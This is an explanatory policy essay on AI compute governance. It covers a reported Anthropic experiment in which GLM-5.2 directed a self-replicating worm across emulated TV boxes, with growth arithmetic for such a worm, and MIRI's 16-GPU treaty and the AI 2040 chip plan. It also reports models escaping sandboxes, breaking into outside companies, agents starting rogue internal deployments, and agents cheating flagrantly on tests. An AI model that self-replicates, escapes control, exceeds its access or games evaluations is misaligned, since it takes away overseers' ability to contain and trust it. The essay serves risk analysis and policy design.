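GLM-5.2 directed the worm from a separate server because the emulated devices were too small to run the model, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, would take up all the memory of 95 of the TV boxes. If investigators found the server and switched it off, the worm would lose the model directing it.

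In October 2026, the open models that were good enough to spread were too big for cheap devices. The study's warning depends on how soon a small model catches up. Zhou and Freeman compared small models released over time and estimated that one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its historical rate. They call this a rough estimate.

Small models that fail at the full sequence may still be close to succeeding, because a modest improvement in reliability on each step could greatly raise their overall success rate. If a model needs ten steps to copy itself and gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all ten in only 35% of attempts. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes all ten in 74% of attempts.

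A small home test shows how unreliable the smallest models still are. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model was given a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules it had been given, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one informal trial of a much smaller model than the ones Anthropic tested. But only models of about this size fit comfortably on a single cheap device, and a model that makes this kind of mistake would probably also try to copy itself to computers that don't exist.

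### Objections to the Anthropic study

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline claimed. According to Nolan, his reasons were that Anthropic's own test software launched the AI programs, the researchers told the programs to spread, and the target machines required no password. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at *The Register* raised similar objections.

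Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself from one cheap device to another. Zhou and Freeman say so too: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They also call their success rate an upper bound because the emulated devices had an open debugging port, a connection meant for technicians, that required no login.

But many real devices have the same open port. In late 2025 and early 2026, a conventional botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf took over about two million devices, many of them off-brand Android TV boxes with this weakness. An agent that could only enter unsecured devices would still have plenty of targets.

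The researchers told the models to spread, which limits what the tests show about whether a model would decide to do so on its own. This limitation matters much less for hardware policy, because a person could give a model the same instruction and then lose control of it. The resulting agent would be just as hard to remove as one that had decided to spread on its own.

### What a slow agent can and can't do

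Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days, which fits the speed of the TV boxes. If the agent had to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands to set up its next copy, it would need about a day and a half at 0.39 tokens a second. The 50,000 figure is a guess, and reading the replies from other machines would take more time.

Growth at this rate is slow for malware but still exponential. With a doubling time of three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. Defenders would have weeks to respond, provided that somebody noticed the first few hundred. The agent also has to replace the copies it loses:

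**new copies per copy = attempts before removal × chance that each attempt succeeds**

The agent's population grows if each copy leaves more than one successor on average, and shrinks if it leaves fewer. If a copy lasts a month and tries to reproduce every three days, it makes ten attempts. At a 15% success rate, each copy leaves an average of 1.5 successors and the agent spreads. If better passwords and software updates reduce the rate to 5%, the average falls to 0.5 and the agent dies out, even though no one has found and removed every copy.

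A model that needs 15 boxes to run also has to take over 15 more before it has another working copy. That copy stops if someone unplugs any one of its boxes, unless it keeps spares. A smaller model would avoid this problem but would make more mistakes.

Such a network would have surprisingly little total computing power. Two million TV boxes, about as many devices as Kimwolf took over, could run roughly 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with 15 boxes per copy. At 0.39 tokens a second per copy, they would produce 52,000 tokens a second. By the earlier estimate, one server with eight H100s can produce up to about 2,900 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model. Eighteen such servers, or 36 at half that speed, would therefore match the output of the two million boxes while running a far more capable model.

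An agent confined to TV boxes could not hold a phone conversation or keep up with a defender who changed passwords every few minutes. It could not train a better version of itself in a reasonable time, or run the best models at all. Nolan reports that some frontier models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model that size would take up 2,500 gigabytes, and holding them would require 32 H100s or nine B300s.

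But a lot of harmful work isn't urgent. Thousands of slow agents could still write scam emails day and night or search for badly protected computers. They might be most dangerous if they waited, with small copies surviving on household devices and installing a larger model whenever they found a good GPU.

### What this does to a rule about large clusters

A policy that monitors only large clusters would miss this kind of agent. Biden's reporting threshold was equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s, and even a register starting at a single H100 would not include a TV box, which doesn't contain an AI chip. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because people already have this hardware at home and use it for ordinary purposes.

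Limits on GPUs could still make such agents less dangerous. If a rogue agent can't find powerful chips outside guarded data centres, it has to run slowly or use a weaker model. The limits would therefore restrict its speed and ability much more than the number of its copies. The benefit depends on how quickly small models improve, since a model that fits on household devices may eventually do what only a large one can do today.

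Security rules for consumer devices address the spread more directly. Since April 2024, Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on internet-connected products. This makes each attempt to break into a new device less likely to succeed, and it doesn't restrict what anyone can compute. But old devices that no longer receive updates will remain vulnerable for years. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommends both making systems harder to break into and preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay".

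### Agents that start inside a data centre

The most capable agents don't have to look for hardware, because AI companies already run them on some of the world's largest clusters. Several incidents in 2026 began on those clusters. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Anthropic disclosed in the spring that a preview version of its Mythos model had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), gained internet access and sent a message. In July an OpenAI model broke into two outside companies. Days later Anthropic announced that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during testing, according to Common Dreams.

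OpenAI's model had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw, while Anthropic's models had access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's models had been told that the environment was simulated and offline, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Both companies were testing models without the safeguards they add for the public. Limiting who may own GPUs would not have prevented these incidents, since both companies were entitled to use the hardware and would be among the first to receive a licence.

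METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined the related danger of rogue deployments, which are sets of agents running on a company's own computers without its knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though it judged that their means were still limited.

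An agent might take extra compute just to finish a hard task, without any wish to escape. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that companies train their models to be very persistent in solving problems, or at least in convincing people that they have solved them. METR found that agents often tried to cheat on its hardest tests, "in flagrant and elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider".

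An agent like this has advantages that a worm on TV boxes lacks. It starts close to the weights of a frontier model, and the chips around it already have the fast links and software that the model needs. It can also be hard to spot. A server with eight H100s is only 0.008% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but on the earlier assumptions that server could run 70 agents. The blacklist in the 2023 proposal would not catch them, because they would be using the same model as the company's legitimate agents. To find them, the company would need to know who started every job and why, and compare this with what each server was doing.

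Keeping GPUs in data centres helps once someone has noticed the problem, because the company knows where its servers are and can cut their power. Nobody can do that for a million household devices. But a policy that moves more of the world's GPUs into a few large data centres puts more of them within reach of an agent that is already inside.

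## The proposed treaty limit of 16 GPUs outside monitored data centres

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a very strict limit on GPU concentration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100 GPUs outside a monitored data centre. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. It mainly covers the training of new models, so it would be less useful against a rogue agent that copies an existing one.

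### What the agreement would restrict

Signatories would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would first look at the code and training data. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities.

The ban would cover models that are now quite ordinary. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the compute the ceiling allows, and training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, took three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above the ceiling in mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but the agreement would forbid any further training run on them above 10²³ FLOP.

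The hardware rule applies to any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network of any speed. Two standard servers with eight H100s each reach the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it.

Owners would have to declare every group of GPUs above the limit and keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. People with smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider a great burden because cloud customers already work this way. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, for example by measuring their power use or rerunning some of the jobs the owner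 had declared.

Most other proposals set far looser limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulatory proposals often cite a cluster speed of 10²⁰ operations per second and a training ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. That speed, which Biden's executive order also used, is over 6,000 times the MIRI limit.

An earlier version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It also sets the limit at 16 GPUs. According to a footnote, this is twice the number that the book mentions as clearly safe (implying eight), but is probably still safe for some time.

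Eight and 16 are both guesses, as the draft states. The choice between them matters little to ordinary buyers, since even eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025. It matters more to someone who wants to run a large model, because a standard server holds eight GPUs and a limit of 16 would allow two servers. The technical body that administers the agreement could later lower the limit to eight.

### Why the limit is 16

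The main reason is the time that a banned training run would take on unregistered hardware:

**time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)**

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them, working at half their capacity, perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed they need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2,000 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs in 2025.

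Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Scher and colleagues use this speed to estimate that training would take two years for 10²⁴ FLOP and about a week for 10²². Somebody with 16 H100s could therefore train small models freely, but reaching the banned level would be impractical.

The limit also had to be high enough that people wouldn't break it by accident. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are the hardest to find.

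One objection is that the limit is much stricter than necessary. On this view, if the largest models of 2025 didn't cause a catastrophe, the rule only has to keep unregistered clusters well short of being able to train comparable models. A reader of the proposal calculated that 64 H100s would need about 50 years to match those models, even if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient.

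The authors replied that their ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶, and that this 500-fold difference explains most of the disagreement. A developer using 64 H100s and 8-bit numbers could reach that ceiling in six months. They chose a low ceiling because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and to leave some margin for better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, better algorithms would eliminate the objector's tenfold margin in about two years. In less than six years, a training run at the treaty's ceiling would produce a model as good as one that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

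For this reason the agreement also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. If those restrictions worked, 64 H100s would probably be as safe as the objector says. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, so it would be risky to rely on the research ban alone. The choice between 16 and 64 depends mostly on how much progress would continue despite the ban.

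### Training over the internet

Sixteen GPUs can't train a frontier model alone, but many small groups of GPUs in different places might train one together, through distributed training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link several of their own data centres and volunteers who pool their hardware over the internet. Volunteer training is the bigger problem for a limit on concentration because it doesn't need any large cluster.

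The main difficulty in training a model across many small sites is the slow connection between them. In an ordinary cluster, the chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits a second. Sites that shared every adjustment at that speed would need 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

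Researchers have found ways to send much less data between sites. Each site can keep its own copy of the model and train it on different data for many steps before sharing its adjustments to the model. It can also leave out the smaller adjustments and round the rest. These methods produce a somewhat worse model for the same amount of compute. Epoch AI extrapolates from tests on one to eight sites that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute as training in one place.

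*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the training run of the same name, the largest with public figures for its size and training data. Participants shared their work only once every 30 steps and compressed it more than 146-fold, so they sent several thousand times less data than in ordinary training. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. A program ranked participants by testing whether samples of their contributions improved the model.

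The usual rule of thumb for estimating the compute of such a run is:

**training FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data**

Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares it with two other models trained over the internet and with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. The sizes and test scores come from Lidin and colleagues. The test, MMLU, consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

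| Model | Where it was trained | FLOP | Share of treaty ceiling | Share of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 6% | 0.01% | 33% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29% | 0.06% | 24% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Llama 2 70B | Ordinary cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 84% | 0.2% | 66% |

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 on this test with a little over half the compute, though better training data may explain some of the difference. It was still years behind the best models. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem "a bit old fashioned" now.

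Joining the run was also expensive. Each of the roughly 20 participants needed at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip more than twice as fast as the H100. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, the company's account of a later run with a model of about a hundred billion parameters, puts the cost at about $50 an hour for each participant and concludes that almost nobody could take part. Eight B200s exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so every participant would have had to register.

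Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training runs conducted over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At the end of 2025, the largest of these runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers will struggle to gather enough hardware.

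Decentralised training runs can reach the treaty's ceiling much more easily than the frontier. Covenant-72B already used about half the compute the ceiling allows, and such runs are growing 20-fold a year, which means they double in size in less than three months. Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as an example of how much computing power the public can pool. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is 20 times the ceiling.

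### The added memory threshold

The proposed treaty already forbids unregistered chips from working together over a network, but enforcing this ban requires detecting violations. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that scattering hardware over many sites would weaken the limit. MIRI therefore added a second threshold, which also requires registration for any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

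The change matters because newer chips often have more memory for the same computing speed. An H200 calculates no faster than an H100, but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Under the original rule, somebody could have kept 16 H200s, with a total of 2,256 gigabytes, without registering them, whereas under the new rule they can keep at most nine.

According to MIRI, the memory threshold would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model and require five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has tried. But more sites would mean more rent, more equipment and more people who know about the operation.

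MIRI relies on other measures to catch what remains. Governments would track most existing chips from the day the treaty took effect, leaving few to hide, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. A secret training network would need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians who visited them to install or repair equipment could report it.

The treaty would protect such whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution and offer them and their families asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues mention cash rewards only as an optional addition, because some governments might see them as payment for betraying one's country. Protection may matter more than money to a technician in an authoritarian state, who would be risking prison.

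Whistleblowers are much less likely to expose a rogue agent on a single server, since it might need only one human helper.

### Finding hidden clusters

The agreement sets a timetable for finding existing clusters, starting with the largest. The table shows this timetable and the methods that Scher and colleagues consider most useful to a country's own authorities. The training times assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half of their full capacity.

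| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to train to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding clusters above this size | Useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, satellites |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, satellites |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, undercover operations |
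| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments for chips, undercover operations |

Most AI chips are in a small number of very large data centres, so governments could start monitoring the majority within days. Spy agencies can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s by their size, heat and power lines. Small clusters would be much harder to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts and fit in a single rack, so satellites can't help locate them.

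Authorities would have to find these small clusters by checking sales records and watching the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records wouldn't show where those chips are now.

The two-year deadline in the timetable contradicts Article V of the treaty, which gives countries 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility. Almost every country would therefore break the treaty in its first year, unless negotiators changed the text or the smallest clusters proved easier to find than expected.

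Larger training runs are much harder to hide. A secret project would need about 16,000 H100s to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, and intelligence agencies would probably find them. It would need only 32 to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. The treaty could therefore stop a secret frontier project much more reliably than a run just above the ceiling.

### What the limit would do about agents

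A site with 16 H100s would take about 1,000 years to train a frontier model, but it could immediately run a strong existing one. On the earlier estimates, it could run up to 140 agents using a trillion-parameter model. Nobody would have to register the hardware or state its purpose. The treaty would therefore do much more to prevent people from training new models than from running copies of existing ones.

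Scher and colleagues accept this. Developers have already published the weights of many powerful models, and the agreement doesn't try to stop people from using them. They argue that governments must act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. After that, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, and they expect such controls to be much more invasive.

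The treaty proposal dates from 2025, when existing models didn't seem capable of advancing AI research very much by themselves. Open models have improved a great deal since then. In the Anthropic experiment of October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 directed a worm that spread to every machine on a small test network. The weights of GLM-5.2's successor would fit on the hardware that the treaty leaves unregistered. If the treaty started today, the agents already in circulation would be more capable than the proposal allowed for.

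People could also keep improving those agents in small ways. After the main training run, Covenant-72B's developers trained it on another 14.8 billion tokens to make it a better assistant. By the six-operations rule, this took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level that requires approval. Sixteen H100s could do it in less than five days. The same amount of training could make an open model better at using a computer.

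MIRI introduced the memory threshold to prevent training, but it would also restrict agents a little. At 4 bits per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold at most 2.56 trillion parameters. That rules out Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest of the open models compared earlier, which has 2.8 trillion. Under the original rule, somebody could have run it on ten unregistered H200s. The next largest model in that comparison has a trillion parameters and would fit.

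Inside the monitored data centres, inspectors would mainly check that nobody was training a banned model. One suggested method is to join the chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster links than inference. An agent that secretly ran extra copies of an approved model would pass such an inspection because it would only be doing inference.

The treaty could still help against agents in the long run. An escaped agent would find few powerful GPUs outside guarded buildings and no newer models to switch to. The danger from cheap household devices depends on small models becoming as capable as today's large ones, and a ban on large training runs and algorithm research would slow that progress. The ban might not stop it, because the training ceiling still allows a developer to train a 30-billion-parameter model on over five trillion tokens.

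### Whether the United States and China would agree

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They argue that this could change if leaders believed that superintelligence had even a 10% chance of causing human extinction. That belief would give leaders good reason to accept the treaty's drawbacks, while those who thought the danger was remote would see the treaty as a ban on the world's most valuable AI research.

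A pause by the United States alone would achieve little, since Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. Chinese customers owned only a little over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so under the treaty the United States would give up a large lead, while China would give up the chance to overtake it. That might make the treaty more attractive to China, unless it suspected that the treaty was meant to keep it behind.

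The proposal includes a gradual route in which the two governments would begin by issuing a joint declaration and exchanging information about large AI systems. They would later notify each other of major training runs and test ways to check how chips are used, and only then negotiate binding limits. Many arms control agreements have come about this way, but the process takes years, and existing models would keep spreading in the meantime.

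Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues think the treaty needs this threat because a single successful project anywhere would defeat its purpose. But governments would have to be very sure of their intelligence before acting, since a mistake could start a war.

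Neither country would have to trust the other's reports, because each would use its own satellites and spies, and the treaty's technical body would share everything it learned with both. A government could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which would give inspectors access within 24 hours of approval. In the meantime, agents of the treaty members could watch the site and search any vehicle that left.

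However, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. If the United States suspected a hidden cluster in China, China could veto the inspection. Under the earlier draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a council of 15 countries could approve an inspection by majority vote. The newer version is probably easier for the two governments to sign, but it is weaker for investigating suspected violations, where they would trust each other least.

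A veto would look suspicious, and satellites would still show most large data centres. But the treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, so each government would depend on the other's police to find clusters of a few dozen GPUs, which are more than large enough for a rogue agent.

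## The AI 2040 plan and the dispute over home computers

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would let companies continue to train better models at a pace that governments agree on, but would move practically every AI chip into an inspected data centre. MIRI's treaty would do nearly the opposite, stopping frontier training for decades but letting anyone keep 16 H100s.

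The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A is the group's proposal for avoiding both. In the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies look weaker once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

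### Where the AI chips would go

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to Plan A, lists the plan's chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Chip factories and buyers such as Google would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would also need permission to resell their chips. Data centres would have to register and show inspectors that they were well protected against cyberattack. Those that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, either the American or the Chinese government could halt the chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes one way this could work, in which American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running.

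The aim is a deal that works even if each country expects the other to cheat. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* explains that new chips are easy to control because so few companies design and make them. Inspectors would trace existing chips through customer records, and the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. The equipment for monitoring what the chips do would take one or two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special-purpose hardware.

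The missing 1.5% would be 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is why the plan has a deadline. But 300,000 H100s would fill 37,500 standard servers, which could immediately run about 2.6 million agents at the earlier rough figure of 70 per server.

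The 98.5% estimate may also be too high. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Inspectors could count the remotely accessed chips, which are in other countries' data centres, but smugglers have a strong incentive to falsify the records that inspectors would rely on. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial remaining uncertainty about secret projects.

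### Limits on phones, laptops and gaming computers

Plan A would leave consumer hardware alone unless production were on track to reach about twice its current level. Governments might then cap total production and let manufacturers trade production permits, require that all consumer chips be unable to train AI, or cap only the chips that can. Alexander expects consumer computing power to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, which implies growth of 8 or 9% a year. An economic boom driven by AI could make this happen sooner.

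The limit exists because many ordinary devices could in principle train a model together. AI 2040 estimates that one frontier training run would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. Alexander argues that even the Chinese government could not enlist that many in secret. But if production grew several times over, someone might obtain the same computing power unnoticed.

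The trigger is based on the amount of hardware, but the number of devices needed for a given ability also depends on algorithms. If the compute required kept falling by a factor of three each year, the estimate MIRI uses, an ability that needs 5% of today's devices would need only about 0.2% of them in three years. *Introducing Plan A* accepts the general point. It says the deal would fail once universities have enough hardware to train a dangerous AI, because neither country could be sure that the other wasn't hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

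Plan A therefore tries to slow down algorithmic progress, while also requiring AI companies to publish their research. A critic in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought these aims were incompatible. The critic wanted to restrict the publication of new learning algorithms, as the United States has long done with military radar, because one of them might make modest hardware dangerous. One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if there was the political will.

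Another commenter, who had worked on the project, preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily while letting algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Under that version, home users would be short of good hardware even if no rule applied specifically to them.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander wrote the defence because critics had called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia". He is a psychiatrist, and he compares the chip rules with US rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies also register, accept inspections and protect their stock against theft. Pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors in the state can consult. The system causes a lot of paperwork and occasional severe shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, and most people never notice the rules.

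Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent. Since the price of a given amount of computing speed falls by about 30% a year, a 5% increase would set buyers back by less than two months. Alexander also guesses that the chip industry, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, would become more heavily regulated than 95% of American industries. Alexander's first estimate was lower.

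The comparison is convincing for factories and large buyers. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to bigger companies, so they should be easier to inspect. The comparison is weaker for the final customer. A patient with a prescription can take Xanax home, but nobody could take an H100 home if all of them had to be in secure data centres. Pills also get used up, whereas a chip lasts for years and may have several owners, so inspectors would have to track it for much longer.

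Alexander adds that the Trump administration imposed customer checks and security requirements on chipmakers in January 2026 with hardly any protest. But those were conditions for selling certain chips to China, so the lack of protest is weak evidence of how Americans would react to limits on what they can buy.

### What owners of powerful computers object to

Alexander promises that "nobody would take your current laptop or cell phone away from you", but many readers were thinking of computers they might build later. One had built a cheap home computer in 2016 out of old server parts and expected to do the same with today's high-end chips once they became affordable. Plan A would largely close this second-hand market, because owners couldn't resell an AI chip without government permission. Alexander doesn't count this among the plan's drawbacks. It would affect few people, but they would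 directly lose something they can do now.

Supporters of stricter limits are more open about it. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defends a limit of about eight H100s per person. It grants that "something would be lost" but argues that setting the limit too low would hamper a few people's interesting projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone. The argument is strong for someone who thinks a slightly larger cluster might lead to extinction, but owners who doubt that have little reason to accept it.

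The reader with the old server parts suggested instead exempting anything that can run from a normal 120-volt American socket, which usually supplies up to 1,800 watts. An RTX 5090, a top Nvidia gaming card, uses up to 575 watts, so a computer with two of them would be close to the maximum. Their combined 64 gigabytes of memory could hold a model with at most 128 billion parameters at 4 bits each. This limit would be easy to understand, and owners would benefit as chips became more efficient. But it would permit more capable agents every year, and the AI 2040 plan is meant to make it possible to stop that growth.

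Other readers feared locks on their own hardware, for which there is a precedent. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass it completely.

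AI training would be harder to detect than Ethereum mining, which repeats one well-known calculation. Training and computer graphics both consist largely of multiplying and adding big grids of numbers, so a lock that blocked this arithmetic would ruin the card for games as well. Some defenders replied that manufacturers could instead leave out the circuits that speed up AI. That would slow training but not prevent it, and it would also affect players, because many new games use the same circuits to sharpen the picture or generate extra frames.

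### How different an H100 is from a gaming card

Much of the argument depends on whether regulators can tell AI chips from other chips. One defender of the plan thought a somewhat arbitrary line would do, since the law has many. American food inspectors, for example, object to apple butter with an average of four or more rodent hairs per 100 grams but accept three. An opponent answered that nobody wants extra hair in apple butter, while chipmakers would earn a lot of money by designing the fastest chip the rule allowed.

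This has already happened with export controls. In October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on the computing speed of chips sold to China, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded the new threshold even though it was a gaming card. Within about two months Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with about 10% fewer processing cores and a speed just under the threshold.

Nvidia's specifications show how close the two kinds of chip are. The table compares the H100 from 2022 with the RTX 5090 from 2025. The speeds are for 16-bit numbers in the mode developers normally use for training. The network row compares a typical AI server with a typical home network.

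| | H100 | RTX 5090 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 989 trillion | 210 trillion | 4.7 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 2.5 |
| Memory speed | 3,350 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1.9 |
| Link to GPUs in the same machine | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 7 |
| Network link to other machines | 400 gigabits/s | 1 gigabit/s | 400 |
| Price | $30,000–40,000 | $2,000 at launch | 15–20 |

Someone who helped write the draft treaty on the book's website guessed that the gap between an H100 and the best consumer GPUs was probably less than tenfold. That is right for the chips themselves on every performance measure in the table. The gap is wider for newer data-centre chips. Nvidia's B300 performs over ten times as many operations per second as the RTX 5090 and has nine times the memory.

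Price is a poor guide to what a chip can do. Alexander says that a device costing less than $40,000 won't contain an H100, but some H100s have sold for about $30,000. At the prices in the table, a gaming card also delivers at least three times as much speed per dollar. The biggest advantage of AI servers is the network that connects them, which isn't part of the chip. Somebody who filled a warehouse with gaming cards could buy faster network equipment too.

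The estimate of 5 to 10% of the world's devices is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. That is at least a couple of hundred million machines, but most are phones and laptops far slower than an RTX 5090. On the earlier assumptions, a secret run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take 16,000 H100s one year. About 76,000 RTX 5090s would match their raw speed. The run would need more than that in practice because the cards have less memory and slower links, but still far fewer than hundreds of millions.

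Such a warehouse would be hard to hide. The cards alone would draw about 44 megawatts, roughly twice as much as 16,000 H100s in standard servers, and a single buyer of 76,000 gaming cards would stand out. A government could watch for large purchases and high power use without regulating home computers. Gamers with one or two cards each are a much smaller concern for training, and rental prices seem to reflect this. One reader found that renting out a gaming card for AI work would earn only a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity would cost.

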